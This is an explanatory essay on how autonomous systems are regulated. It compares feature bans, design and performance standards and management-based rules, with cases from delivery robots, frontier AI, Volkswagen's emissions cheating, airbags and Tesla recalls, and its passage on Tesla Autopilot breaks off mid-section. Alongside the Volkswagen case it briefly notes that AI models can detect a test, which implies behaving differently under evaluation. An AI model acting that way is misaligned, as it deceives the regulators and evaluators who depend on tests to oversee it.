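# Feature-level bans and performance standards in the regulation of autonomous systems

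## What is the difference between banning a feature and setting a performance standard?

Autonomous systems are machines and programs, such as driverless cars, delivery robots and AI agents that write and run their own code, that act without a person directing each step. With a feature-level ban, a regulator forbids a particular thing such a system does. With a performance standard, the regulator sets a level of safety, such as a maximum crash rate, and lets the maker decide how to reach it.

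A feature ban and a performance standard can lead to opposite decisions about the same machine. A ban can prohibit a system even if it hurts fewer people than the humans it replaces, and a dangerous system can meet a performance standard if nobody knows how to measure the danger. Most regulatory regimes combine both with other kinds of rules, and one statute may contain dozens of separate commands, so individual commands are easier to classify than whole laws.

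### Capability, feature and use

A small delivery robot, for example, might carry meals around a city. If its wheels can climb a kerb and its software can steer among pedestrians, then driving on the pavement (sidewalk) is one of its capabilities, meaning something the system can do. If the maker switches that capability on and sells it as "pavement mode", it becomes a feature. When a restaurant sends the robot down a crowded pavement at lunchtime, it is making use of that feature.

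A ban can target a capability, a feature or a use. "No delivery robot may be able to climb a kerb" bans a capability, so the maker has to redesign the wheels. "No maker may supply a delivery robot with pavement mode enabled" bans a feature. The maker can comply by changing the software settings, though a determined customer might change them back. "No person may operate a delivery robot on a pavement" bans a use. The restaurant operating the robot has to obey, and the maker can go on selling the same machine. Inspectors can check the wheels in a workshop, but they have to watch the streets to enforce the ban on use.

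Arguments about AI law are often about what the law should target. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe a debate over whether to regulate AI models or what users do with them. They would rather regulate the large companies that build the models. One of their objections to rules on use is that these rules still burden the developer, because customers who face compliance costs are slower to adopt the product.

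### Four kinds of rule

A feature-level ban forbids a system from having, offering or using a named capability or feature, however well the system performs otherwise. For delivery robots, the simplest wording is "No delivery robot may drive on a pavement." The ban would apply even if the maker proved that its robots injure fewer people than bicycle couriers do. Some regulators cannot impose such a ban: the Miami Herald reports that Florida's cities cannot ban delivery robots because state law gives the machines the same rights on the sidewalk as a pedestrian.

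A design standard prescribes the means, such as a required component or method. For example, it might require a delivery robot on a pavement to carry a headlight, sound a warning while it moves and have a limiter that holds it to walking pace. The headlight and warning sound are modelled on the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 244-17* (2017), which governs tests of sidewalk robots and requires headlights that work at night and a warning noise loud enough for nearby pedestrians and cyclists.

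A ban is a design standard that prohibits something instead of requiring it. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, from the US National Academies, separates rules about means from rules about ends, and a rule about means can require a firm either to take an action or to avoid one. Requiring a robot to have a headlight and banning it from the pavement are both rules about means, and neither sets a limit on injuries. The ban leaves the maker more choice, though. The headlight rule fixes how the robot must make itself visible, even if the maker has a better idea, while the pavement ban leaves the maker free to use the road, a cycle lane or the air.

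A performance standard sets a required result and lets the maker choose how to achieve it. A standard might allow a company's delivery robots to injure no more than one pedestrian per million pavement trips. The company might meet it by slowing the robots, improving their cameras, or not running them when children are travelling to and from school. The usual example is an emissions limit, which The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* describes as requiring a firm to keep its pollution below a set level by any method it chooses.

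The regulator still has to pick the right result. A robot that freezes whenever a person comes near would easily meet the injury limit but could leave a wheelchair user stranded behind it. Residents raised that problem at a public meeting on San Jose's draft rules for delivery robots, according to San José Spotlight's *San Jose to develop regulations for delivery robots*. The draft requires companies to remove stalled robots "within a reasonable amount of time". This is also a performance standard, but it is looser than "within ten minutes" and leaves more to the judgement of the firm and the inspector. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) draws the same contrast between a loose rule that vegetation beside a railway must not become a fire hazard and a tight rule that it must be kept at least three feet from the track.

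A management-based rule requires a firm to analyse its own risks, write a safety plan and follow it. For the robot, such a rule could read, "Before operating on pavements, a company must list the ways its robots could injure or obstruct people, write a plan to control each of them, follow the plan, keep records, and revise it every year." This rule does not mention headlights or set an injury rate. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguish the three types of rule by the stage at which they intervene. Management-based rules intervene when a firm plans, design standards when it acts, and performance standards when its output appears.

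An example from food safety shows how much planning the law can require. Under rules that the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996, a meat processor has to trace its production on a flow chart, find the points at which it can control contamination, choose its own limit for each point, and say how it will check the limit and what it will do after a breach. Government inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples, but the firm does not need their approval before it starts.

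The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) notes that people sometimes call management-based rules "performance-based", and the National Academies list that label under both headings. A law that its sponsors call performance-based may therefore not require any particular level of performance.

### Before sale, during use, after harm

Each kind of rule can also apply at different times. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) distinguishes legal intervention before an act, after an act whether or not it does harm, and after harm. A fence around a reservoir stops people from polluting it, a fine for running a hotel without sprinklers applies even if no fire breaks out, and a lawsuit for damages is possible only after somebody has suffered a loss. In Shavell's analysis, waiting for harm makes more sense when the state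 knows less about the danger than the firm does, and acting earlier does when the firm could not pay for the harm.

For a product, these moments are approval before sale, conditions during use, and recall or liability after harm. Pairing each moment with each kind of rule gives a grid, and the delivery robot can provide an example for each cell.

| What the rule targets | Before sale | During use | After harm |
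|---|---|---|---|
| A forbidden feature (ban) | No sale with pavement mode enabled | A fine for each trip on a pavement | After an injury, the maker disables pavement mode in every robot sold |
| A required means (design standard) | No sale until an inspector has seen the headlight | A fine for running without the headlight | After a night-time injury, the maker fits brighter lights to every robot sold |
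| A result (performance standard) | No sale until trials support the claimed injury rate | The permit lapses if the fleet exceeds the rate | The company pays for each injury |
| The firm's own planning (management-based rule) | No sale until the regulator has accepted the safety plan | Auditors check that the company follows the plan | The company investigates the injury and revises the plan |

Drug approval belongs in the row for results, before sale, because a company may not sell a medicine until a regulator has evaluated the evidence that it is safe and works. The prohibitions in Article 5 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act belong in the row for bans, and they cover both sale and use. A car recall comes later, after a safety defect is found in vehicles already on the road. The manufacturer must then notify owners and fix the defect, often by a remote update if the defect is in software.

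### Where the categories blur

Suppose the city writes its ban as "A delivery robot must never drive on a pavement." A company objects that no machine is perfect, and the city changes the text to "A delivery robot must drive on a pavement on fewer than one in a million trips." The ban is now a performance standard, though only the permitted rate has changed, from zero to just under one in a million.

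The change makes a breach harder to prove. One photograph of a robot on a pavement proves a breach of the ban, but it proves very little about the revised rule, because a robot that strays once in a million trips on average has a 63% chance of straying at least once in any given million. Compliance is harder to prove than a breach, since the regulator would need about three million trips without an error to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a million. No number of clean trips can establish a rate of zero. That is a reason to move a ban from the use to the feature or the capability, because an inspector can see that a wheel is too small to climb a kerb.

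Enforcement makes the distinction even less clear, because a city that revokes a permit only at the third offence in practice allows two. San Francisco's 2017 rules for sidewalk delivery robots can fairly be described as either a ban or a permit scheme. The Robot Report calls the city's decision a ban and says it kept the robots out until a company received the first test permit in 2019. The ordinance sets up permits for testing and prohibits any other operation.

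Design and performance standards also overlap. Coglianese and colleagues, summarising a workshop of regulators and researchers, treat them as the ends of a spectrum. A performance standard for a single pump may leave an engineer hardly any choice of design, while some design standards carry an equivalency clause, which lets a firm use another method if it can show that it works as well as the prescribed one. A ban could carry such a clause: "No delivery robot may drive on a pavement unless its operator shows that it injures no more people than a human courier." This would be a performance standard with the burden of proof on the operator, whereas a ban in the strict sense would apply regardless of any evidence of good performance.

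### Why the choice arises for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many different tasks, and companies build them into many products. Which models count as frontier changes as the technology improves, so the term is hard to define in a statute. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, relied mainly on training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, and set its threshold at 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o1-mini, released around the same time, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below that threshold.

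The problem has grown since. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company's frontier models have mostly used no more than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous backslashN (2026) saw this as bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. Kaplan also discusses a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how well a raw model compresses text. This measure is incomplete too, because it doesn't account for the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

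Even once the frontier is defined, the robot's rules are hard to apply to frontier models. The robot does one job in public view, so a city can specify pavement driving in a ban and count injuries for a performance standard. In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) identify the models' many functions as the central difficulty for regulators. A ban has to single out one ability, but the models' abilities overlap. For example, the skill of finding flaws in a program helps both an owner who wants to repair them and an attacker. A performance standard needs an agreed result to measure. In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum accept that an AI-assisted braking system could take the same test as any other brakes, but they doubt that a regulator could specify and monitor all the outputs that matter from a model with no fixed purpose. The worst outcomes are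 also rare, and participants in the 2002 workshop observed that regulators have to predict performance for rare catastrophes because they cannot measure it directly.

Regulators would nonetheless hesitate to leave these harms to the maker's discretion. Ball and Ramakrishnan include large-scale cyberattacks and help with biological weapons among the risks that frontier systems may soon pose. Coglianese and Crum favour management-based rules as the main instrument, with narrow prescriptions where a risk is well understood, such as requiring a chatbot to respond to requests for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis line. Management-based rules don't require regulators to name every dangerous ability or agree on a safe rate in advance. But a company that writes an adequate-looking plan and follows it has complied, even if the plan missed the danger.

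## When does each approach work better?

Economists tend to favor performance standards by default, because firms differ and each knows its own business better than a regulator does. In an invented example, a city wants two delivery-robot companies to halve their injury rates. Slowing down would cost $1,000 per robot per year at a company with short routes and $5,000 at a company with long ones. Better cameras would cost either company $2,000 per robot per year. If the city orders both companies to slow down, the total for one robot from each is $6,000 a year. If it orders cameras, the total is $4,000. If it sets only the injury rate, the company with short routes slows down, the other buys cameras, and the same safety costs $3,000.

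The saving from a performance standard can grow over time, because firms keep looking for cheaper methods. In *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019) discuss a court's comparison of a rule that cars must have lights with a rule that drivers must be able to see in the dark. The two rules have the same effect for now, but if infrared equipment ever becomes cheaper than headlights, only the second will let carmakers switch. They also argue that requiring a technology guarantees its sellers a market, which gives firms a reason to lobby for such rules. Firms can also have a reason to lobby for a ban if it removes a feature that only a competitor offers.

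American presidents of both parties have accepted the argument for performance standards. Since the early 1990s, a presidential order has directed federal agencies to specify performance objectives wherever feasible, and President Obama repeated the instruction in 2011. The evidence is much weaker than this agreement suggests. At a 2002 workshop on performance-based regulation, Cary Coglianese and colleagues asked participants for any systematic study comparing performance standards with other kinds of rule. They also searched the academic literature and asked an international mailing list, and found none. Lori Bennear and Coglianese still knew of no study comparing the two approaches on the same problem when they later wrote *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* for The Regulatory Review. Research does support pollution taxes and tradable permits, but these let firms with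 high costs do less and firms with low costs do more, whereas the uniform limits regulators usually set for safety require the same of every firm.

### What the regulator has to be able to measure

Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has persistently criticized enthusiasm for performance standards, though he does not oppose the standards themselves. In The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, he argues that the case for them depends on the assumption that firms will come close to achieving the results the law demands. If they don't, their savings may come at the public's expense. For the assumption to hold, an agency has to specify the right result, measure it, and keep monitoring it after firms have adapted to the rule.

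Setting a performance standard takes more knowledge than it seems to. To set a good emissions limit, for example, an agency needs to know how much illness a given amount of pollution causes. The workshop's participants noted that regulators sometimes understand such relationships poorly.

A regulator can easily measure emissions from a factory chimney with a continuous monitor, but has only predictions about a nuclear meltdown. The computer models that produce these predictions cannot simulate every scenario, and the firm that builds the model benefits from reassuring results. One participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm interprets its own data favorably and sincerely believes the result.

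Monitoring matters because firms respond to whatever the regulator measures. Some cheat, and others obey the letter of the standard in a way that defeats its purpose, which Coglianese calls teaching to the test. A regulator can also target too narrow a result, as he shows in his Regulatory Review essay on pitfalls. American regulators once required medicines and hazardous household products to come in containers that children could not easily open. Manufacturers complied, but adults struggled with the containers too, and some left their aspirin bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators took years to add a test of whether adults could open the containers.

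Telling firms exactly what to do avoids some of these problems. An inspector can check for a component more easily than for an injury rate, and a small firm may prefer an instruction to paying to work out its own method. A ban has the same practical advantages. The workshop's participants suggested that design standards might be better when the risk is high and existing technology is known to work well. But one participant called prescriptive rules a "fig leaf", because they can hide the fact that people may not know what level of safety the rules deliver.

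### Deciding in advance or case by case

A lawmaker also has to decide how much of a law's content to settle before anyone acts. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analyses that choice in economic terms. He calls a command a "rule" if lawmakers settle its content in advance and a "standard" if a judge or inspector fills it in afterwards. His rules include both "robots may not drive on pavements" and "robots may injure no more than one pedestrian per million trips", although the second is a performance standard in the ordinary sense. "Robots must travel at a reasonable speed" is a standard in his sense.

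In Kaplow's sense of the terms, rules cost more to write than standards but less to apply. Suppose a city must spend $1 million on research to choose a good speed limit, and each dispute over a "reasonable speed" costs $10,000 more in advice and hearings than a dispute over a numerical limit. The research would pay for itself after 100 disputes. Deciding in advance what the law requires therefore suits conduct that is common and similar from case to case, while rare or varied conduct is cheaper to judge as it comes up.

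He adds that people are more likely to follow a rule if they can easily find out what it requires, whereas they can only guess at content that a court will supply later. However, a simple rule prohibits some harmless conduct and misses some dangerous conduct. A pavement ban, for example, keeps a robot off an empty pavement at night, when it would hurt nobody, but does nothing about a robot that drives dangerously on a cycle path.

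For a new technology, these considerations conflict. Regulators know little because they have seen few cases, which favours waiting. But if they wait, they learn what the rule should have been only from the first serious accident, and some accidents are too harmful to allow even once.

### A worked example

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much the quality of the test matters. Suppose that 90% of the systems companies want to sell are safe and 10% are unsafe, and that nobody can tell them apart by looking. A safe system is worth 10 to society, and an unsafe one does 200 in harm. The regulator has a test that costs 1 per system. It wrongly rejects 10% of the safe systems and wrongly passes 20% of the unsafe ones. The share of unsafe systems that a test or review lets through is called the false-pass rate.

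If the regulator allows free sale, the average system yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11. If it bans all the systems, the yield is 0. If it allows only the systems that pass the test, it keeps nine-tenths of the benefit from safe systems (8.1) and one-fifth of the harm from unsafe ones (4). After subtracting the cost of the test (1), the performance standard yields 3.1, the highest of the three.

The standard's lead over the ban is fragile. At a false-pass rate of f, the standard yields 8.1 − 20f − 1, which falls below zero when f exceeds about 0.36, making the ban better. If an unsafe system does 2,000 of harm instead of 200, that threshold drops to about 0.036. In the table, only one assumption changes at a time.

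| Assumption | Free sale | Ban | Performance standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | −11 | 0 | 3.1 |
| The test costs 4 | −11 | 0 | 0.1 |
| The test passes half of unsafe systems | −11 | 0 | −2.9 |
| The test passes every unsafe system | −11 | 0 | −12.9 |
| An unsafe system costs 2,000 | −191 | 0 | −32.9 |
| 99% of systems are safe | 7.9 | 0 | 7.5 |

A test that passes every unsafe system is worse than no test, because the regulator pays for it and still rejects some safe systems. When 99% of systems are safe, even a fairly good test isn't worth its cost.

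The regulator also has to measure its test's false-pass rate. The obvious way is to run the test on systems already known to be unsafe and count how many pass. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.355, the regulator would need to see the test reject seven such systems in a row, and to be equally confident that it is below 0.0355, it would need to see 83 rejected in a row. So as the possible harm grows, the regulator needs both a better test and far more evidence that the test is better, and it may not have 83 unsafe systems to run the test on.

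### Volkswagen's diesel engines

American law limits the nitrogen oxides that a car may emit and lets the manufacturer decide how to meet the limit. Volkswagen's diesel cars met it in laboratory tests, but *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, by Coglianese and Nash, reports that they emitted more than 40 times the permitted level on the road. The onboard computer apparently detected the laboratory equipment, ran the engine cleanly during the test, and then switched to a mode that favoured power and fuel economy. The deception lasted nearly seven years and led to a $14.7 billion judgment against the company.

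The cars that cheated in laboratory emissions tests passed virtually every time, and the results could not have revealed the cheating because a cheating engine produced the same readings as a clean one. The same problem arises with AI models that can detect a test.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces the limit, had faced a similar problem before. In the 1990s it tested heavy truck engines at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged the results. Manufacturers built engines that passed, but after some time on the open road, the engines' computers changed the fuel mix. The trucks emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, which Coglianese and Nash say may have contributed to more than 4,100 premature deaths. The agency sued in 1998, and the manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million but disputed that they had broken the rule against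 "defeat devices", equipment that turns down emissions controls outside the test.

That rule was a ban, and Volkswagen broke it along with a performance standard. Regulators missed both breaches because they weren't checking cars on the road. The cheating came to light after a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two Volkswagens in ordinary driving. Coglianese therefore blames weak monitoring and still thinks emissions limits can be worth having. A design standard might not have done better, since software that turns down an engine's emissions controls could also switch off a device that the law requires. A ban on diesel cars would have been much harder to evade, because an inspector can identify a diesel engine, but it would also have denied drivers the diesels that met the limits.

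Better monitoring costs more. Montgomery and colleagues quote Coglianese's description of how the EPA kept adding layers to its emissions tests until engine makers needed teams of engineers to understand them. In the worked example, raising the cost of the test from 1 to 4 removes almost all of the standard's advantage over a ban.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

Volkswagen knew that its cars exceeded the limit, but in New Zealand, builders, inspectors and regulators mostly failed to realise there was a problem. A 1986 review had found that the country's prescriptive building rules were inefficient and hindered cheaper methods, and the Building Act 1991 replaced them with a performance-based code. According to May's *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2004), either the local council or a private certifier could confirm that a building complied, councils had to accept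 the private certificates, and the Act did not require inspections during construction.

Builders adopted a Mediterranean style with a continuous outer skin, known as monolithic cladding, and left no drainage cavity behind it. They also began using untreated timber for the frames. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, stress that the decisions to use the cladding and the untreated timber were made at different times for different reasons. Each removed one of a conventional house's defences against damp. In a wet climate, the cladding leaked and the frames rotted.

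Estimates of the damage vary widely. Zuccollo and Hensen report between 22,000 and 89,000 affected homes and a liability of NZ$11.3 billion. *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* (Easton, 2010) gives that sum as the lowest estimate, about 6% of annual GDP. The highest is NZ$33 billion, which assumes that 110,000 dwellings would each cost NZ$300,000 to fix or replace.

Accounts also differ on what the code required. Bennear and Coglianese write that it covered durability and stability but not weatherproofing. May, who draws on the official inquiry, reports that it did contain requirements on external moisture, but they lacked detail and there were no approved methods for meeting them. May's version is more specific and closer to the original record, and it fits Kaplow's analysis. Thousands of builders were putting up similar houses in the same climate, and each had to judge whether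 a new wall would keep water out. It would have been cheaper to settle that question once, in advance, with a tested design or a physical test that every new wall had to pass.

The performance approach has defenders even here. The economist Brent Layton, whose work Zuccollo and Hensen build on, used a cost-benefit analysis to estimate a net cost of about $1.4 billion in 1991 values. The country would have broken even if the new code had raised the industry's productivity by 1.8% a year, but the analysis does not show that productivity rose that much. May's defence is stronger. Similar cladding failed in Vancouver and in parts of the United States under more prescriptive rules, so he thinks New Zealand's old code would not have prevented the leaks, though the authorities would probably have caught them before they became a crisis. He blames the poorly trained certifiers and the lack of oversight.

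Official reviews partly agreed with him and kept the performance-based approach. Mumford's *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* (2010) describes the regime that followed in 2004 as "still performance-based but more conservative". By 2004, many of the builders and architects responsible had wound up their companies, and councils and taxpayers paid much of the bill. A performance standard relies on someone being answerable for the result, which is difficult when a defect takes ten years to show.

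### Airbags and the average man

Early American airbags passed a crash test that did not represent everyone at risk. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US car-safety standards, required a crash into a rigid barrier at 30 miles an hour. The front seat held an unbelted dummy representing an average-sized man, according to the Mercatus Center (1998). Airbags that met the standard killed children and small adults in minor crashes. Coglianese attributes the deaths to the choice of dummy, because manufacturers tuned the bags for a man's size and weight.

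An earlier NHTSA proposal, *Motor vehicle safety standards*, supports part of this account by confirming that the crash tests of the time used only dummies of the average adult man. But NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000), the rule that changed the tests, attributes the deaths to how close people were to the airbag when it began to inflate, which is when its force is greatest. Height, weight, sex and age were not the common factor. By April 2000 investigators had confirmed that airbags had killed 158 people: 92 children, 60 drivers and 6 adult passengers. Eighteen of the children were infants in rear-facing seats directly in front of the airbag, and nearly all of the older children were unrestrained and had moved forward as the car braked.

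Drivers' size mattered because short drivers tend to sit nearer the wheel. But the test also needed to put a dummy right next to the airbag, because a smaller dummy in the usual position would not have exposed the whole danger.

The same bags had saved an estimated 5,303 lives, about 34 for each confirmed death. The ratio was much better for drivers (4,496 saved and 60 killed) than for front passengers (807 saved and 98 killed, nearly all of them children). A regulator who looked only at the total would rightly have seen a great success but missed a serious problem in the passenger seat.

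NHTSA kept the performance standard for air bags and improved the test. The 2000 rule added dummies representing small women and young children, and let manufacturers choose between a bag that inflates gently and a sensor that switches the bag off when a child is in the seat. The sensor option resembles a feature ban limited to one situation, but a manufacturer can avoid it by making the bag inflate gently. NHTSA phased in these requirements between September 2003 and August 2006.

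Deaths had begun to fall well before that. Over their first 27 months on the road, vehicles from the 1998 model year had 0.48 airbag deaths per million registered vehicles, compared with 1.43 for the 1996 and 1997 models, a drop of 66%. Many manufacturers had made their bags less forceful, helped by an alternative test that NHTSA had introduced. In cars with passenger airbags, the share of infants and toddlers riding in the back also rose, from about 70% in 1995 to about 90% in 1999. NHTSA attributes the decline to both changes but does not say how much each contributed, so the decline cannot be attributed entirely to the better rule.

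### How bans fail

A regulator that bans a feature doesn't have to measure performance, but it does have to define the feature, and people can switch to something just outside the definition. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a law that forbids AI developers to use racial variables. A model can still learn to discriminate from zip codes, which correlate with race. They add that the ban could backfire by preventing developers from finding and correcting the discrimination. A developer who is not allowed to use racial data cannot check how the model treats different racial groups. The legislature could extend the ban to zip codes and everything else that correlates with race, but developers would then lose much useful information.

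A ban is less valuable when people replace the banned systems with something harmful. The worked example assumed they don't, and so gave the ban a value of 0. If the substitute causes a social loss of 4 for each system banned, the ban's value falls to −4, and the performance standard remains the better choice until its false-pass rate reaches about 0.56, up from 0.36.

A ban loses the benefits of whatever it forbids, even if nobody evades it. If the United States had banned airbags at the start, it would have prevented the 158 confirmed deaths they caused, but lost the estimated 5,303 people they saved. Such losses are easy to overlook because a regulator under public pressure will hear from the families of people whom a product killed, but seldom from people who would have died without it. The losses are also harder to measure. NHTSA could investigate each airbag death individually, but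 it had to infer the lives saved by comparing death rates in cars with and without airbags.

Bans also go out of date. Suppose the only available test passes half of all unsafe systems, so the performance standard yields −2.9 and the ban is the right choice. A few years later, manufacturers have improved and 99% of systems are safe. With the same test, the performance standard would now yield 6.9 and free sale 7.9, while the ban would still yield 0. The regulator may not notice that systems have become safer, because a product that nobody can sell has no accident record. Coglianese and Crum expect this problem to be severe in AI, where the technology changes quickly and regulators know less about it than developers do.

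Defenders of bans can at least partly answer each of these objections. Loopholes matter less when the banned thing is a physical component or an act that anyone can recognise, and more when it is a variable in a statistical model. Lost benefits are a reason to ban narrowly, but they may be acceptable where one failure would be catastrophic. In the worked example, a harm of 2,000 makes the ban better than a test that catches 80% of unsafe systems, even though nine systems in ten are safe.

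Obsolescence is the easiest problem to deal with, because a ban can be temporary. When monolithic cladding began to fail in Vancouver, the authorities there imposed a moratorium that was to last until Canada updated its building code to address the failures.

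## What happens when a car regulator has a driving feature switched off?

NHTSA, the US car safety regulator, has obtained two very different remedies for Tesla's driving software. In 2022 Tesla decided to remove a feature from 53,822 cars, ten days after first discussing it with the agency. In 2023 Tesla kept a feature found in more than two million cars but gave drivers more warnings, and within five months NHTSA was asking whether the warnings worked. The two cases are hard to compare directly, because drivers used the second feature far more and people had died using it. But they show fairly well what a regulator can check after a remedy.

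### Standards and defects

NHTSA issues federal motor vehicle safety standards under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, usually called the Safety Act. The Act defines these as minimum standards for performance and requires the agency to state them in objective terms, so that two laboratories testing the same car would get the same result. In 1972 a federal appeals court sent an early airbag standard back to NHTSA because the agency had described the test dummy too loosely to ensure consistent results.

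Manufacturers certify their own cars. NHTSA does not approve a model before it goes on sale, though it can test cars afterwards and ask to see the manufacturer's evidence. Tesla's robotaxi, the Cybercab, has no conventional steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla certified that the car met every applicable standard and put a small number into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The agency opened an audit the same day. Among other things, it is asking how far Tesla based the certification on deciding that some standards don't apply to such a car.

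NHTSA wrote most of its standards for cars with a human driver, and they cover equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts. None of them sets a driving test or a maximum crash rate for an automated system. The closest is Standard 127, which the agency issued in 2024 for automatic emergency braking. It requires new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to brake for pedestrians day and night. The original deadline was September 2029. A test track can reproduce those situations, so NHTSA could write an objective test for them.

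Other changes accommodate cars without a driver. In 2022 NHTSA adapted its crash-protection standards to vehicles with no steering wheel. In January 2025 it proposed a voluntary programme in which companies would open their safety processes to review, an approach closer to a management-based rule. In September 2025 it announced plans to adapt its standards on gear selectors, windscreen wipers and defrosters, and lights to vehicles without a driver.

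Since the standards cover so little of the driving itself, NHTSA relies mainly on its power over defects, which a car can have even if it meets every standard. The manufacturer must fix a car free of charge if either the company or the agency determines that it creates an unreasonable risk to safety, according to an agency notice to owners reproduced in The Auto Channel's *Official NHTSA Recall Summary December 11, 2023* (2023). The Act does not define "unreasonable" numerically. In Kaplow's terms this is a standard, whose content officials and judges supply case by case. In a 1975 case about General Motors truck wheels that broke, often under heavy campers, a federal appeals court held that a part can be defective even when owners misuse it, provided the misuse is foreseeable.

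Investigations usually start with complaints or crash reports, but anyone can petition for one. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that in September 2026 a petitioner sent the agency three video links and alleged that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. A case begins as a preliminary evaluation. According to Land Line, NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis if it finds enough evidence to suggest that the problem may be real and significant. Companies usually recall their cars voluntarily during this process, and Waymo has recalled its driverless cars under the same law. If NHTSA finds a safety defect and the company refuses to recall the cars, a panel considers whether to force a recall, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*.

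Remote updates have made it harder to tell when a company has carried out a recall. A manufacturer can now change every car it has sold without telling the regulator that anything was wrong. Teslarati reports that after Tesla sent out one Autopilot update this way, NHTSA reminded the company that it must notify the agency when it finds a safety defect, and asked it to file a recall or explain why it would not.

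### The rolling stop

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance package. It steers, accelerates and brakes on ordinary streets, but the driver has to supervise. In October 2020 Tesla gave a small group of customers a test version with a feature called "rolling stop". The feature let the car go through an all-way stop, an intersection where every driver faces a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping.

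Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for the feature to work. The driver had to have enabled it, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. The software also had to detect no relevant moving cars and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition was not met, the car was supposed to stop completely.

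Tesla met NHTSA about the feature on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on 20 January to disable it. The company knew of no crashes, injuries or warranty claims connected with it. Tesla planned to begin sending out the update in early February, and owners only had to install it. Tesla reported on the recall form that 100% of the cars had the defect, because the defect was the feature working as designed.

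Tesla's recall of its rolling-stop feature was in effect a feature-level ban, although it applied to one company and was negotiated. Another manufacturer could have introduced a rolling stop without violating the recall, though it would have known that NHTSA was likely to object. State traffic laws require a full stop at a stop sign, so NHTSA and Tesla could agree on what the car should do without estimating a crash rate.

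After the feature was removed, the software could still enter an intersection with a stop sign without coming to a complete stop. This was one reason Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with the test version of FSD in February 2023. The software could also drive straight on from a turn-only lane. Tesla's remedy was an update to improve how the software handled such manoeuvres.

Drivers have since reported some of the same behaviour. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent to Tesla, cites 62 complaints, 14 crash-related reports and 4 media reports about possible traffic violations by cars using FSD. They include driving through red lights, entering opposing lanes and, again, going straight on from turn-only lanes. NHTSA was still investigating these allegations when it sent the letter. If they are accurate, the violations were mistakes, and Tesla has no setting for running red lights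 that it could disable. A rule against running red lights would be easy to write, but Tesla would still have to do all the engineering needed to make its cars obey it.

### Autopilot's warnings

Autopilot is a simpler Tesla system that combines two functions. One keeps the car at a set speed and a safe distance from the vehicle in front, and the other keeps it in its lane. The driver has to watch the road throughout.

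In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed a long investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, NHTSA analysed 956 crashes reported up to the end of August 2023. It excluded 489 for reasons such as insufficient data, the other driver being at fault or Autopilot being off. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. At least 13 of the 467 crashes were fatal, and 14 people died in them.

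NHTSA said the problem arose because Autopilot was easy to engage and did much of the steering, which encouraged drivers to trust it, but did too little to make sure they were paying attention. The agency calls the result foreseeable misuse, which can make a car defective under the 1975 ruling.

NHTSA began presenting its concerns to Tesla on 16 October 2023. On 12 December, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars and accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes a five-part remedy. Tesla enlarged the text of its alerts and moved them higher on the screen in two models. It monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on and as they approached traffic lights and stop signs off highways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost access to Autopilot for a week.

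The remaining change dealt with drivers who did not realise that Autopilot had stopped steering. A driver who nudged the wheel could cancel the steering but leave the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed but no longer followed the lane. Tesla added an option that cancelled both together, which made the car slow noticeably. But on cars already sold, the owner had to find this option in a menu and turn it on. NHTSA's testers found that they could change the setting while driving.

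On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the defect. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that had the new software, none with a reported injury. The agency had also tested a car with its cabin camera covered and could not identify any difference in when warnings began under the old and new software. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried "to do the least possible remedy".

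NHTSA sorted the 20 crashes into the same categories as the earlier 467.

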